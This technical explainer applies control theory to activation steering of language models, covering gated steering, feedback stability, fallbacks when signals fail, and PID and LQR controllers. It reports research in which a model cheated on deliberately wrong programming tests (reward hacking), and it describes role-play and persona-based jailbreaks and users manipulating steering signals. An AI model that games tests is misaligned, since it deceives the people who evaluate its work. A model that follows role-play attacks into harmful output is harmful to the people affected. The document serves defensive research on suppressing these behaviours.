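strength = c · h + c₀

new h = h + strength × d

Here d is an ordinary steering vector of length 1, c is a learned sensing vector and c₀ is a learned constant. The paper writes the strength more compactly as c · [h, 1]. If c is zero, the strength is fixed. Training adjusts only c and c₀, so that the steered model assigns a high probability to example answers. Each task used ten examples.

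CLAS raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 86.5% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 74.4% to 88.0% on Llama 3.1 70B. The largest gains, about 35 points, were in avoiding repetition and solving maths problems step by step. On refusing toxic requests, the task closest to a safety control, fixed steering already scored 95% and CLAS did no better.

A fast signal can also change the steering partway through an answer, which a prompt-level signal cannot do. In one demonstration, CLAS made one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative, and left a third unchanged.

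CLAS comes closest to meeting the requirement that a signal should capture the plant's response, because its signal is trained on results. However, CLAS can score well even with a bad steering vector. When random directions replaced the steering vectors, it still scored 72.4% on Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 32.0% for fixed steering. Good results with CLAS are therefore weak evidence that the steering vector represents the intended behaviour.

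### Choosing which numbers to change

All of these gates control the steering vector as a whole. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add a gate for each number in the activation, which they call a neuron:

new h = h + strength × gate × (m₁ ⊙ m₂) ⊙ v

The gate comes from CAST or DSAS. The masks m₁ and m₂ are lists of zeros and ones, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so a neuron changes only if both masks have a 1 at its position.

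The mask m₁ is fixed in advance and selects neurons that carry information about the unwanted behaviour. For each neuron, Fereidouni and colleagues estimate the probability that its value in a random unwanted example exceeds its value in a random wanted one. A probability of 0.5 means the neuron carries no such information. With 700 examples of each kind, they keep neurons whose probability is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

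The mask m₂ is recomputed at every token. It selects neurons whose current value is more likely under the unwanted behaviour than under the wanted one, assuming the values are normally distributed under both. If a neuron averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with the same spread in both, m₂ is 1 for that neuron when its value is above 1.

On Gemma 3 4B, under the same limits on side effects as in the DSAS tests, the toxicity rate was 6.52% without steering, 3.52% with DSAS, and 0.48% with DSAS and both masks. Adding only m₁ to DSAS gave 2.06% and adding only m₂ gave 1.26%, so most of the gain from the masks came from m₂, which responds to the current value. On Qwen 3 1.7B, the rate was lower with m₂ alone (1.86%) than with both masks (2.32%).

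The mask m₂ treats wanted and unwanted contexts as equally common. Suppose a neuron's value is three times as likely in toxic text as in harmless text. If half of all contexts are toxic, a context with that value has a 75% probability of being toxic. If only 1% are toxic, the probability is about 3%, yet the mask still applies steering. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest assuming a lower rate for products with mostly harmless traffic, where false alarms matter more.

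| Method | When it reads the signal | Possible strengths | Can steering move the signal within a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Once, from the prompt | Off or one fixed value | No |
| DSAS | Every token, at each steered layer | From zero to a maximum | Yes |
| CLAS | Every token, at each layer | Any value, positive or negative | Yes |
| GAPS | Every token, for each neuron | Off or the value from CAST or DSAS | Yes |

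### Hidden coupling

When steering changes the signal that sets it, it creates a feedback loop that the designer may not have intended. Control engineers call the resulting extra terms in the equations hidden coupling terms. Leith and Leithead explain that these terms arise because the scheduling variable is held constant in the design but changes with the plant's state in the finished system, which changes the controller's output. Boufrioua and Boukhezzar warn that the mismatch can badly degrade performance or even make the system unstable.

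CLAS provides a simple example across layers. Suppose something nudges the activation by a small amount δ. With the strength frozen, the nudge passes through the steering step unchanged. In fact the strength also changes, by c · δ, so the nudge becomes

new δ = δ + (c · δ) × d = (I + dcᵀ) δ

Here c is only the part of the sensing vector that multiplies h, and I is the identity matrix. The Jacobian of the steering step is I + dcᵀ, so the step multiplies a small change in h along d by 1 + c · d.

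Suppose d is the same at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and the layers otherwise pass this component on unchanged. If c · d is 0.1 at every layer, the nudge grows by a factor of 1.1³², or about 21. If c · d is −0.1, the nudge shrinks to 0.9³², or about 0.03, of its original size. A frozen analysis, which checks stability as if the signal never changed, gives a factor of 1 in both cases.

The sign of c · d has a direct interpretation. If c is −k × d and c₀ is k × target, the CLAS strength becomes

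strength = k × (target − projection of h on d)

This is the proportional controller from cruise control, with c · d equal to −k. A small negative c · d pulls the activation towards a setpoint, and a positive one amplifies any departure from it. Real layers change the activation and use different steering vectors, so the factor of 21 is only illustrative. CLAS's good scores also make runaway growth unlikely on its test tasks. A reviewer can still calculate c · d at each layer from the learned vectors, then change an activation slightly with steering on to measure the combined effect. When several CLAS gates run together, each can also change the others' signals.

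Hidden coupling across tokens can make a loop unstable even when every fixed strength is safe. Suppose a designer builds a sigmoid gate for context B that uses the alignment score as its signal:

strength = 8 × σ(−10 × s)

At the target, s is 0, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the strength is 4, exactly what context B needs. With any frozen strength, 80% of an error carries over to the next token, so the loop looks stable. But the strength depends on s, and the true factor is

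factor = 0.8 + g × (change in strength per unit of s)

A sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, so near the target the strength changes by −8 × 10/4 = −20 per unit of s. With g = 0.1, the factor is 0.8 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.2, so each error has the opposite sign to the last and is 20% larger.

If the score starts at 0.1, the next scores are −0.105, 0.109 and −0.111. The swings stop growing because the gate can't go below 0 or above 8, and the score ends up alternating between about −0.12 and 0.12. The strength alternates between about 1.9 and 6.1. By Taimeskhanov and colleagues' square law, a strength of 6.1 does about 2.3 times as much harm to ordinary text as the required strength of 4. A reviewer who watched only the score might still approve this loop, because the error is small. An on/off gate, which is the limit of a sigmoid as it gets steeper, can oscillate similarly.

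Reducing the gate's slope from 10 to 4 makes the factor 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so a small error almost disappears at the next token. In context B, any slope below 9 is stable. A context that needed the same strength but was twice as responsive would have half that limit, so the designer has to check the most responsive context in each regime.

The gentler gate also shows why the alignment score can't identify the context. With this gate, the score is about 0.62 in the spreadsheet conversation (context A), which needs no steering.

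### Do gates still work on steered activations?

DSAS has a related problem, because its classifiers learn from unsteered activations but run on activations that earlier layers have already steered. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that this is harmless, because if earlier layers have moved an activation away from the toxic region, the next gate gives a lower value and steers it less. They also note that all their results come from models with steering switched on.

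Their explanation describes negative feedback, which is helpful while it is gentle. For a steering vector v, the factor at one layer, for a nudge along v, is

factor = 1 + strength × gate × (1 − gate) × (w · v)

The vector w points towards toxicity and v points away from it, so w · v is normally negative. A modest strength makes the factor slightly less than 1, so errors shrink. If the strength or the classifier's slope is too large, the factor falls below −1 and the correction overshoots by more than the original error. Raising the strength, as DSAS often requires, therefore also increases the hidden coupling.

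Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained a version of the gates together with the steering, so that each gate learned from steered activations. If the mismatch were serious, this version should have done much better. Its toxicity was lower on Gemma 2 2B (1.6% against 2.3%), higher on Qwen 2.5 1.5B (5.2% against 4.0%) and about the same on Qwen 2.5 7B. The two versions also differed in their gate function and steering transformation, but the results are still reasonable evidence that the mismatch across layers does little harm in these models.

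Average toxicity and perplexity are limited evidence about individual tokens, because they may not reveal a steering strength that jumps up and down at every token. Training on steered activations doesn't rule out such jumps either, because CLAS and the version of DSAS trained this way both learn from text that is fixed in advance. Their training includes the effect of steering on later layers, but not the loop in which steering changes the next token and that token changes the steering. The designer should therefore record the gate's value at every token of freely generated replies.

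### Reducing the coupling

Reading the signal below the first steered layer removes much of the coupling between the steering and the signal. Activations there depend only on the text so far, because the edits happen in later layers, so steering can change the signal only by changing which tokens the model writes. Reading the signal only from the user's messages removes this influence too, except when the user reacts to a steered reply.

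Another way is to run an unsteered copy of the model over the same text and read the signal from the copy. The signal can then come from any layer, but the computation roughly doubles.

Smoothing makes a fast signal slower. If the designer replaces s in the unstable gate with a running average that weights the previous average 90% and the new score 10%, errors near the target still oscillate, but they now shrink by about 15% per token. However, the average takes about seven tokens to register half of a sudden change.

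Control engineers can also keep an endogenous signal and adjust the design for it. In one approach, described by Leith and Leithead, engineers choose a controller whose local behaviour is right with the extra terms included. Boufrioua and Boukhezzar describe other approaches that cancel the terms, although some remedies fail in certain cases or complicate the controller. For a language model, including the terms means testing the loop with the gate running instead of at a series of fixed strengths.

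### When the signal fails

Aircraft can lose their scheduling signals too. Autopilots and flight control systems get airspeed from air-data sensors such as the pitot tube, a forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. When the air-data system fails on some advanced US Air Force fighters, the controller switches to a fixed set of standby gains. According to Coldsnow's 2009 Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, *Alternative Methods to Standby Gain Scheduling Following Air Data System Failure*, the aircraft then can't use a large part of its normal flight envelope, handles worse and is more likely to go out of control.

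Coldsnow tested three alternatives in a simulator. Two kept the schedule but drove it instead with either an airspeed estimated from inertial data or the inertial velocities themselves. The third was a controller that needed no schedule. The results suggested that an aircraft could remain controllable with little loss of performance.

NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1995) describes the crash of an aircraft that lacked an adequate fallback. The X-31, an inherently unstable experimental aircraft, depended on a single, unheated source of air data. Ice formed on the source, and the aircraft went out of control and crashed. According to Aviation Week's *Pitot tube icing caused X-31 crash*, the investigators found that the ice had led to a misconfigured flight control system. NASA learned from wind-tunnel research after the accident that the experimental probe was more prone to icing. Such a failure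 is dangerous because the signal can still look usable when it is wrong.

A steering signal can be missing, outside its usual range or manipulated. A signal that is missing, for example because the code that reads the activation crashed, is the easiest of the three to detect.

An unusual activation is harder to notice, and DSAS and CLAS respond to it differently. The DSAS sigmoid turns a large positive score into a value near 1 and a large negative score into a value near 0, so an unusual activation can look like a confident classification. The designer should therefore check the score before the sigmoid is applied. CLAS has no upper limit on its steering strength, so an unusually large activation can produce unusually strong steering. A safety control would need to cap the strength within the range the designer has tested.

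Manipulation means that a user finds wording that moves the signal without changing the request. The prompts in the toxicity and refusal tests came from public datasets whose creators were not trying to fool these gates, so a designer needs separate tests for manipulation. A second signal with different weaknesses, such as a classifier that reads the text instead of the activations, would make manipulation harder. Disagreement between the two signals would also be a reason to use the fallback.

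The simplest fallback is to hold the last good strength. This is reasonable for a few missing readings within a reply, because the context probably hasn't changed, but it becomes risky when a new message arrives. If the controller holds a strength of 4 from the role-play (context B) after the user switches to a spreadsheet (context A), a score that starts at 0 reaches 1.95 after three tokens and then approaches 4.

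A longer failure calls for a fixed correction that is tolerable everywhere, like the fighter's standby gains. In the running example, this is the best fixed strength, 1.33. The designer can choose a higher value if drift in the role-play is more dangerous than steering a spreadsheet conversation too much. The designer can also limit what the model may do while it runs on the fixed correction, for example by disabling role-play, just as the fighters were kept to a restricted envelope.

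If no fixed correction is acceptable, the system should refuse. The refusal has to come from outside the steering loop, since a refusal vector may depend on the same faulty components. It can be a fixed message or a transfer to a person. Refusing also has drawbacks, especially for a user in distress.

The fallback should be chosen deliberately, because otherwise a detail of the gate can determine it. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues note that DSAS with a useless classifier reverts to ordinary steering, since the gate then stays near 0.5 everywhere. They also test a version that multiplies the strength at each layer by 2 × accuracy − 1, or by zero if that is negative. Steering then has half its usual strength if the classifier is right 75% of the time, and none if it is right half the time. This protects ordinary text from a bad classifier, but if the steering is a safety control, classifiers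 no better than chance would disable it.

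## Designing the correction within each regime

Once the scheduling signal has identified a regime, the controller must apply a correction that suits it. The options range from adding one vector at every token to recalculating the correction at every layer. They differ in what the designer computes offline, before deployment, and what the controller measures online, while the model generates text. The more elaborate methods often suppress an unwanted behaviour further, but their advantage over a well-tuned simple method can be small, and some reduce the model's fluency or knowledge.

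### A fixed vector

The simplest correction adds the same multiple of a steering vector to every activation in the regime. The designer computes the vector and tunes the strength offline. At run time, the controller measures only the scheduling signal. In the running example, the strength is 0 in the spreadsheet conversation (context A) and 4 in the emotional role-play (context B).

A good fixed vector can be hard to beat. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a model from reward hacking, which here means passing a test by cheating instead of doing the task. They gave Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model, programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that only a cheating program could pass. Without steering, the model cheated on 27% of them and solved 75% of the original problems, which had correct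 tests. They then optimised a vector to make honest continuations more likely and cheating ones less likely. Adding it at every reasoning token cut the cheating rate to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the original problems.

Written instructions against cheating did almost as well, with a cheating rate of 2%. A designer should therefore compare any steering method with a good prompt, although Meek and colleagues expect instructions to become less reliable in very long tasks.

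A fixed vector pushes every activation, including those that need no correction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others in three models. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. The number of side effects depended heavily on the steered behaviour. On Gemma 3 4B, steering the model's initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed 9.

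### A different vector for each regime

Some contexts need a push in a different direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) gives an example from role-play attacks, in which a user gets harmful answers by asking the model to play a character. A stronger push towards refusal reduced the drift into character but produced degenerate text. In a test at a single layer, the attack succeeded 38% of the time with a push towards refusal, 79.5% with a push away from the character, and 17.5% with both.

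A designer can compute a separate vector for each regime by hand, but *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds groups of similar activations automatically. The method works with attention heads, the parallel units that make up self-attention, and has four steps.

1. Record each head's activations on examples with and without the wanted behaviour, such as truthful and untruthful answers.
2. Sort the examples with the behaviour into a few clusters, and do the same for those without it. Wang and colleagues try two to six clusters on each side.
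3. Pair each cluster without the behaviour with one that has it. The difference between their centres is a steering vector. Among all possible pairings, keep the one whose vectors point in the most similar directions.
4. While the model runs, use the head's current activation to select one of these vectors, and add it.

Suppose a head's activation is a pair of numbers. The clusters without the behaviour have centres (0, 0) and (0, 4), and those with it have centres (3, 0) and (3, 5). Pairing them in the order listed gives the vectors (3, 0) and (3, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.95. Pairing them the other way gives (3, 5) and (3, −4), whose similarity is −0.38, so IDEEA keeps (3, 0) and (3, 1). If the clusters are equally large, the average of these two vectors, (3, 0.5), is the difference between the overall means, which steering with a fixed vector would apply to every input.

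The steering formula is

new a = a + strength × σ × (selected vector)

Here a is the head's activation and σ is the standard deviation of its activations in the training examples. The clusters, vectors and strength are set offline, and the controller measures a online. One selection rule, nearest-cluster, uses the vector of the cluster whose centre is closest to a. Another, min-perp, uses the vector with the smallest component perpendicular to a, so that steering changes the activation's direction as little as possible.

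Wang and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model can look truthful on such questions by refusing to answer, so the main score combines the share of truthful answers with the share of informative ones. For Llama 2 7B, the results were:

| | Truth × information | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.567 | 37% |
| ITI: one vector for each selected head | 0.509 | 31% |
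| CAA: one vector at one layer | 0.757 | 15% |
| SEA: the same projections for every input | 0.873 | 8% |
| IDEEA, min-perp | 0.785 | 8% |

ITI is the closest comparison because it also steers selected heads, though it gives each head only one vector. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single vector tends to push a model into generic refusals. The table supports only part of this explanation, since the unsteered model refused more often than the model with ITI. The share of uninformative answers rose from 37% to 45% under ITI, but refusals did not cause the rise.

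Across six models, min-perp improved the score by 34% on average, compared with 16% for ITI and 17% for SEA. A version of IDEEA scored highest on four models, and SEA scored highest on the other two, including Llama 2 7B. Input-dependent vectors are therefore useful but not always best. On a toxicity test with Llama 3 8B, nearest-cluster raised the share of safe answers from 74% to 85%, but a fixed vector from a sparse autoencoder raised it to 92%.

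More flexibility also made IDEEA worse. Letting each activation combine any cluster on one side with any cluster on the other lowered the score on all six models compared with the nearest-cluster method. Letting the number of clusters vary between heads lowered it again.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that edits in early layers change the activations that later heads receive, so the clusters may no longer fit. IDEEA also keeps the strength constant, so it doesn't give contexts A and B the different amounts of the same push that they need.

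### Activation capping

Activation capping pushes only when an activation has moved too far. Lu and colleagues introduced it for the Assistant Axis, the direction from role-play towards a model's usual assistant behaviour. With a vector v of length 1, the rule is

new h = h + max(0, floor − projection of h on v) × v

This version of capping sets a minimum, or floor, on the activation's projection onto a direction v. If v is (1, 0) and the floor is 2, the activation (0.5, 7) becomes (2, 7), while (3, 7) stays the same. The designer computes v and the floor offline for each layer, and the controller measures the projection online at every token. An upper limit works the same way for a direction that represents unwanted behaviour.

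Some evidence suggests that a low projection on the Assistant Axis is a warning sign. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen 3 32B to play a character in its first reply and then sent it a harmful request. A lower projection in the first reply correlated with a higher rate of harmful second replies (roughly 0.4 to 0.5), and first replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. But the angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. The projection therefore measures departure from the model's usual behaviour, which is not always harmful.

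To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues measured the projections of 912,000 responses in which the model behaved normally or played a character. They compared floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. This floor is close to the average projection of normal assistant responses, so capping probably also edits a lot of ordinary text.

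Capping a single layer was not enough. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, all in the middle to late layers. With these settings, harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based attacks fell by nearly 60%. Performance did not fall on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

Without steering, such attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave at least a quarter of them successful. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings based on these same tests, so the effect on new prompts may be somewhat smaller.

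They then replayed several long conversations with capping switched on. In one, Llama 3.3 70B had originally endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped model identified the messages as signs of serious distress and encouraged contact with other people. The replay kept the user's messages fixed, so it does not show how a real user would react to the new replies.

Meek and colleagues reduced reward hacking by capping the activations' projection onto a direction that separates decisions to cheat from decisions not to. This projection was volatile shortly before the model cheated, which suits a method that responds to extreme values. Capping reduced cheating from 27% to 3% or less without significantly changing the share of ordinary problems solved. It did not outperform the fixed optimised vector, but it changed the activations less.

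The main risk is using a floor that is wrong for the regime. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the Assistant Axis of Qwen 3 32B separately in 31 languages. The average activation for normal responses was above the English floor in English but below it in the other 30 languages. A cap designed in English would therefore push even the model's default behaviour in those languages, and the push would be largest in languages with little training text.

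The vectors also differed between languages, with cosine similarity to the English vector ranging from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Yet using a language's own vector instead of the English one made little practical difference. In attacks in nine languages, steering towards the assistant at the highest strength cut harmful answers from 51% to 23%, and the two vectors gave similar results. At a low strength, the language's own vector did better by 1.8 percentage points. A designer who treats languages as regimes may therefore be able to use one vector for all of them, but needs to recalibrate the floor. Meek and colleagues likewise reused their vectors in a new domain but reset the thresholds, using 91 examples.

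In control terms, capping is proportional feedback with a gain of 1 that acts only below the floor. There it removes the whole error at the edited layer, so a small nudge along v disappears. Above the floor, it leaves the nudge unchanged. A cap therefore can't amplify a nudge along v at that layer.

Feedback of this kind can still disrupt the rest of the model. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a push that depended on the current activation destabilised RWKV, a model that carries an internal state from token to token. The same kind of push steered a transformer too strongly. The researchers used a constant push instead.

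### Proportional and integral control in the running example

A cap sets the measured projection directly. In the running example, steering has to work against the pull of the context. The proportional rule is

strength = K × (0 − s)

The designer chooses the gain K offline for each regime, and the controller measures the score s online. As before, an error changes by a factor of 0.8 − g × K at each token:

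| Gain K | Factor in context A (g = 0.2) | Factor in context B (g = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| 6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

With a gain of 12, errors in the role-play (B) change sign and shrink to 40% of their size at each token. In the spreadsheet conversation (A), the same gain makes them grow by 60% at each token. Steering is twice as effective in A, so a schedule with a gain of 6 in A and 12 in B gives both contexts the same stable response, with errors multiplied by −0.4 at each token.

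The rule leaves the score in B below its target of 0. The context pulls the score down by 0.4 at every token, so the score settles at −0.4 / (0.2 + 0.1 × 12) = −0.29. Holding it at 0 would take a strength of 4, but the rule produces no strength when s is 0. At −0.29, it produces 3.4. A higher gain reduces the offset, but the score stops settling once the gain reaches 18, where the formula still gives an offset of 0.2.

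One way to remove the offset in a typical role-play is to add a base strength for the regime, so that the rule in B becomes 4 + K × (0 − s). But in a more intense role-play, with b = −3 instead of −2, the score would settle at −0.14.

An integral term, like the one in cruise control, removes the offset without knowing b:

strength = K × (0 − s) + K_I × (sum of all errors so far)

The strength can stop changing only when the error is zero. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) proves that, for an equation of the same form as the running example's, the loop is stable exactly when

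−1 < 0.8 − g × K < 1 and 0 < g × K_I < 2 × (1.8 − g × K)

Inside this region, the error goes to zero and the strength converges to the value that the context requires. With K = 12 in context B, K_I has to be below 12. The table shows the score in B after a conversation moves there with s at 0:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 12, no integral | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.29 | −0.28 |
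| K = 12, K_I = 6 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.16 | 0 | −0.06 | 0 |
| K = 4, K_I = 2 | −0.40 | −0.48 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.20 | −0.12 |

The last row bears on whether to schedule at all. According to *Noise Out, Bias In*, a controller with both terms tolerates any positive responsiveness below 1.8 / (K + K_I / 2). For K = 4 and K_I = 2 the limit is 0.36, which covers contexts A, B and C (the request for advice after a bereavement, with g = 0.3). One unscheduled controller therefore reaches the target in all three.

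It takes five tokens to come within 0.25 of the target in B, compared with two for the faster gains, but this hardly matters in a 200-token reply. Its strength also peaks at 4.4 instead of 7.2, which disturbs the text less. A designer who only had to handle these three contexts could reasonably do without a schedule. Contexts where steering has the opposite effect, or that need a different vector or floor, would still require one.

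A plain sum of errors can build up while the controller cannot correct them, a problem called integral windup. Eshraghi and colleagues instead use a leaky integral, a running average in which old errors fade. Their controller, CLABS, sets the probability of steering each token from the current error and this average.

In the long run, a leaky integral acts like extra proportional gain, so it reduces the offset but does not remove it. In context B, a proportional gain of 6 alone would leave the score at −0.5. Adding a leaky integral with a gain of 30 and a memory of about ten tokens brings the score to −0.11. The loop still meets Eshraghi and colleagues' stability condition, whereas a proportional gain of 36 alone would make it unstable.

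### PID Steering

Nguyen and colleagues apply the same ideas across layers. Their method is named after the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the standard three-term controller in industry. At layer k, it adds the vector

u(k) = K_P × r(k) + K_I × (sum of r over earlier layers) + K_D × (r(k) − r(k − 1))

Here r(k) is the average activation for prompts with the wanted property minus the average for prompts without it. The proportional term responds to the difference at the current layer. The integral term builds up if the difference persists from layer to layer. The derivative term responds to how fast the difference changes, which damps the overshoot that the integral term can cause.

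In Nguyen and colleagues' account, common steering methods use only the proportional term. Their first proposition says that such methods are stable for a suitable gain but leave a lasting error. If the error were a single number, it would change from one layer to the next according to

next error = A × (1 − K_P) × error + w

A is the layer's average amplification of a small change, and w is a disturbance that arises because prompts differ from one another. Let M be the largest amplification at any layer, and let q = M × |1 − K_P|. If q is less than 1, then

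|error at layer k| ≤ qᵏ × |initial error| + (largest |w|) / (1 − q)

The effect of the initial error dies away, and a bounded disturbance produces a bounded error, a property control engineers call input-to-state stability. If A and w settle to constant values, the error settles at w / (1 − A × (1 − K_P)), which is nonzero unless w is zero. With A = 1.2, w = 0.2 and K_P = 0.5, the error settles at 0.5. Raising K_P to 1 makes the error converge fastest, but it still settles at 0.2.

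The integral term can cancel the part of the disturbance that steering can affect. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the error under proportional control levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

On Gemma 2 2B, the full method cut toxic completions from 4.17% to 0.51%, compared with 0.68% for Mean-AcT, the same procedure with only the proportional term. On Llama 3 8B, toxicity fell from 5.80% to 0.72%, compared with 1.21% for Mean-AcT. Repeated runs varied by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, so the advantage of the extra terms is uncertain. On Gemma, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 53.1% to 51.3%.

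In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou object that PID Steering is effectively open loop because it computes its control signals offline from averages over training prompts.

The objection is sound, and it limits the integral term, which removes the average offset in the training data but not the offset in an unusual conversation. In the running example, a designer might find that role-plays need a strength of 4 on average and apply it to all of them. A more intense role-play, with b = −3, would then settle at a score of −1. An integral term updated online from the measured score would raise the strength to 6 and bring the score to 0.

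Skifstad and colleagues also built an online version, S-PID, which measures the error in the current activation. On Qwen 2.5 14B, toxicity was 0.60% with S-PID and 3.52% with PID Steering, which was no better than the unsteered model's 3.26%. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, the two versions differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. S-PID and PID Steering use different targets, so online feedback may not explain all of the improvement on Qwen. In the same tests, PID Steering had higher toxicity than Mean-AcT on Gemma (0.86% against 0.50%), the reverse of Nguyen and colleagues' result.

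### Linear-quadratic steering

A proportional controller with one gain for all layers ignores how later layers will amplify or shrink its push. Skifstad and colleagues propose A-LQR, which accounts for this with a linear quadratic regulator that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared pushes.

Suppose the last layer turns an error e into 1.5 × e + push. If the designer gives the remaining error and the push equal weight, the best push is −0.75 × e, which leaves an error of 0.75 × e. If the push has a tenth of the error's weight, the best push is −1.36 × e, which leaves 0.14 × e. The regulator starts with this calculation at the last layer and works backwards, so the gain at each layer accounts for the effects of all later layers.

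The resulting rule at layer k is

new h = h + (setpoint − projection of h on v) × G v

Here v is the layer's steering vector, scaled to length 1, and G is the gain matrix. The setpoint is λ times the steering vector's original length, and the designer chooses one λ for all layers. Multiplying v by G can change its direction, so the push may not point in the direction that the controller measures.

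The designer computes the steering vectors, Jacobians and gain matrices offline. This takes a lot of memory for a large model, but the same gains work for every prompt because the Jacobians are fairly similar across prompts. The controller uses true feedback because it measures one projection at each layer online. Skifstad and colleagues also derive a bound on its error, but it has no integral term, so a constant disturbance can still leave an offset.

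A-LQR reduced toxicity further than any other method in the tests on all four models below, although S-PID came close on Qwen 2.5 32B, with 0.28%. A second model, Mistral 7B, measured the perplexity of the output:

| | Toxic completions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16% → 0.18% | 8.95 → 12.26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14% → 0.12% | 6.74 → 8.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26% → 0.12% | 8.30 → 9.01 |
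| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.72% → 0.22% | 8.61 → 8.83 |

Perplexity rose much less for the two larger models. The choice between A-LQR and Mean-AcT is less clear on Gemma, because Mean-AcT reached 0.50% toxicity with a perplexity of 8.70. A-LQR prevented about three more toxic completions per thousand, but its output was noticeably less predictable. Whether the reduction in toxicity is worth the less predictable output depends on how much harm a toxic completion would do in the regime.

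A-LQR had a different side effect in the tests on truthful answers, where it lowered MMLU accuracy on some models. On Qwen 2.5 14B, it raised the combined score for truth and information on TruthfulQA from 53.2 to 76.3, but MMLU accuracy fell from 78.8% to 71.7%. Accuracy also fell by about seven points on the 32B model, but it did not fall on Llama 3 8B. ODESteer, a competing method, raised the 14B model's TruthfulQA score to 71.6 and left its MMLU accuracy at 78.1%.

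When Skifstad and colleagues used A-LQR against toxicity on the same 14B model, MMLU accuracy fell by less than one point. A controller that preserves capability in one regime may therefore fail to do so in another, even with the same model and method. Each regime's correction needs its own capability test, at the setpoint and gains that the schedule will use.

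## Interpolating between regimes

Some conversations fall between regimes. A user may ask for help with a household budget while describing a divorce, and a graded gate may then give a reading halfway between the spreadsheet conversation (context A) and the emotional role-play (context B). The designer has tested a correction for A and another for B, but the controller needs one for everything in between. The usual answer is to interpolate, and there are several things to interpolate:

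| Quantity | Halfway between A and B |
|---|---|
| Strength | 2, the average of 0 and 4 |
| Gain | 9, the average of 6 and 12 |
| Steering vector | The average of the two vectors |
| Controller output | Half of each controller's push, with both controllers running |
| Whole controller | One controller whose coefficients are all averages |

For a rule without memory, such as the proportional rule, averaging the gains and averaging the outputs give the same correction. The results differ once the controllers have integral terms, because averaging the outputs keeps two running sums of past errors, while averaging the gains keeps one.

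### Interpolating a gain

With a gain of 6 in context A and 12 in context B, each token multiplies an error by −0.4 in both. In a context exactly halfway between them, with a responsiveness g of 0.15, a gain of 8 would give the same factor, because 0.8 − 0.15 × 8 = −0.4. Linear interpolation gives a gain of 9 instead, which changes the factor to −0.55. Errors shrink a little more slowly, but the loop is still stable. The midpoint is the least stable point on the line between the two contexts, so the loop is stable along the whole line.

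Interpolation is more likely to cause instability when the design points are far apart. If context B had a responsiveness of 0.05, it would need a gain of 24. Halfway, the responsiveness would be 0.125 and the interpolated gain 15, which gives a factor of −1.08, so errors would grow. In this example, the midpoint is unstable when one context is more than about 3.7 times as responsive as the other. The designer can add a design point in the middle, or interpolate the responsiveness and calculate the gain from it as 1.2 / g.

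These calculations assume that a halfway reading means a halfway plant. That is reasonable for an aircraft, which has to pass through the intermediate speeds. But a classifier can also give a halfway reading because it is uncertain which regime applies. If the conversation is actually about a spreadsheet, a gain of 9 gives a factor of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and an error changes sign at every token without shrinking. When a halfway reading reflects uncertainty, the lower gain of 6 is safer than the average because it is stable in both contexts.

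### Two safe corrections with an unsafe average

If the plant stays the same, the average of two stable gains is always stable with one score, but it can be unstable with two.

Suppose the designer measures a reply's warmth x and its caution y, both as departures from a target of 0. Without steering, each departure halves at every token. In one regime, the correction adds warmth to cautious replies. In the other, it adds caution to warm replies. With e₁ = (1, 0) for warmth and e₂ = (0, 1) for caution, the system is

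next (x, y) = 0.5 × (x, y) + K (x, y)

K₁ = 2e₁e₂ᵀ, which adds 2y to the warmth

K₂ = 2e₂e₁ᵀ, which adds 2x to the caution

Each eigenvalue of this system is the factor by which a particular combination of x and y grows or shrinks at each token. The loop is stable if all the eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. The last column starts from x = y = 1.

| Correction | Eigenvalues | Warmth after 1, 2, 3 and 4 tokens |
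|---|---|---|
| K₁ alone | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.5, 2.25, 1.63, 1.06 |
| K₂ alone | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06 |
| Average of K₁ and K₂ | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5, 2.25, 3.38, 5.06 |
| Sum of K₁ and K₂ | 2.5 and −1.5 | 2.5, 6.25, 15.6, 39.1 |

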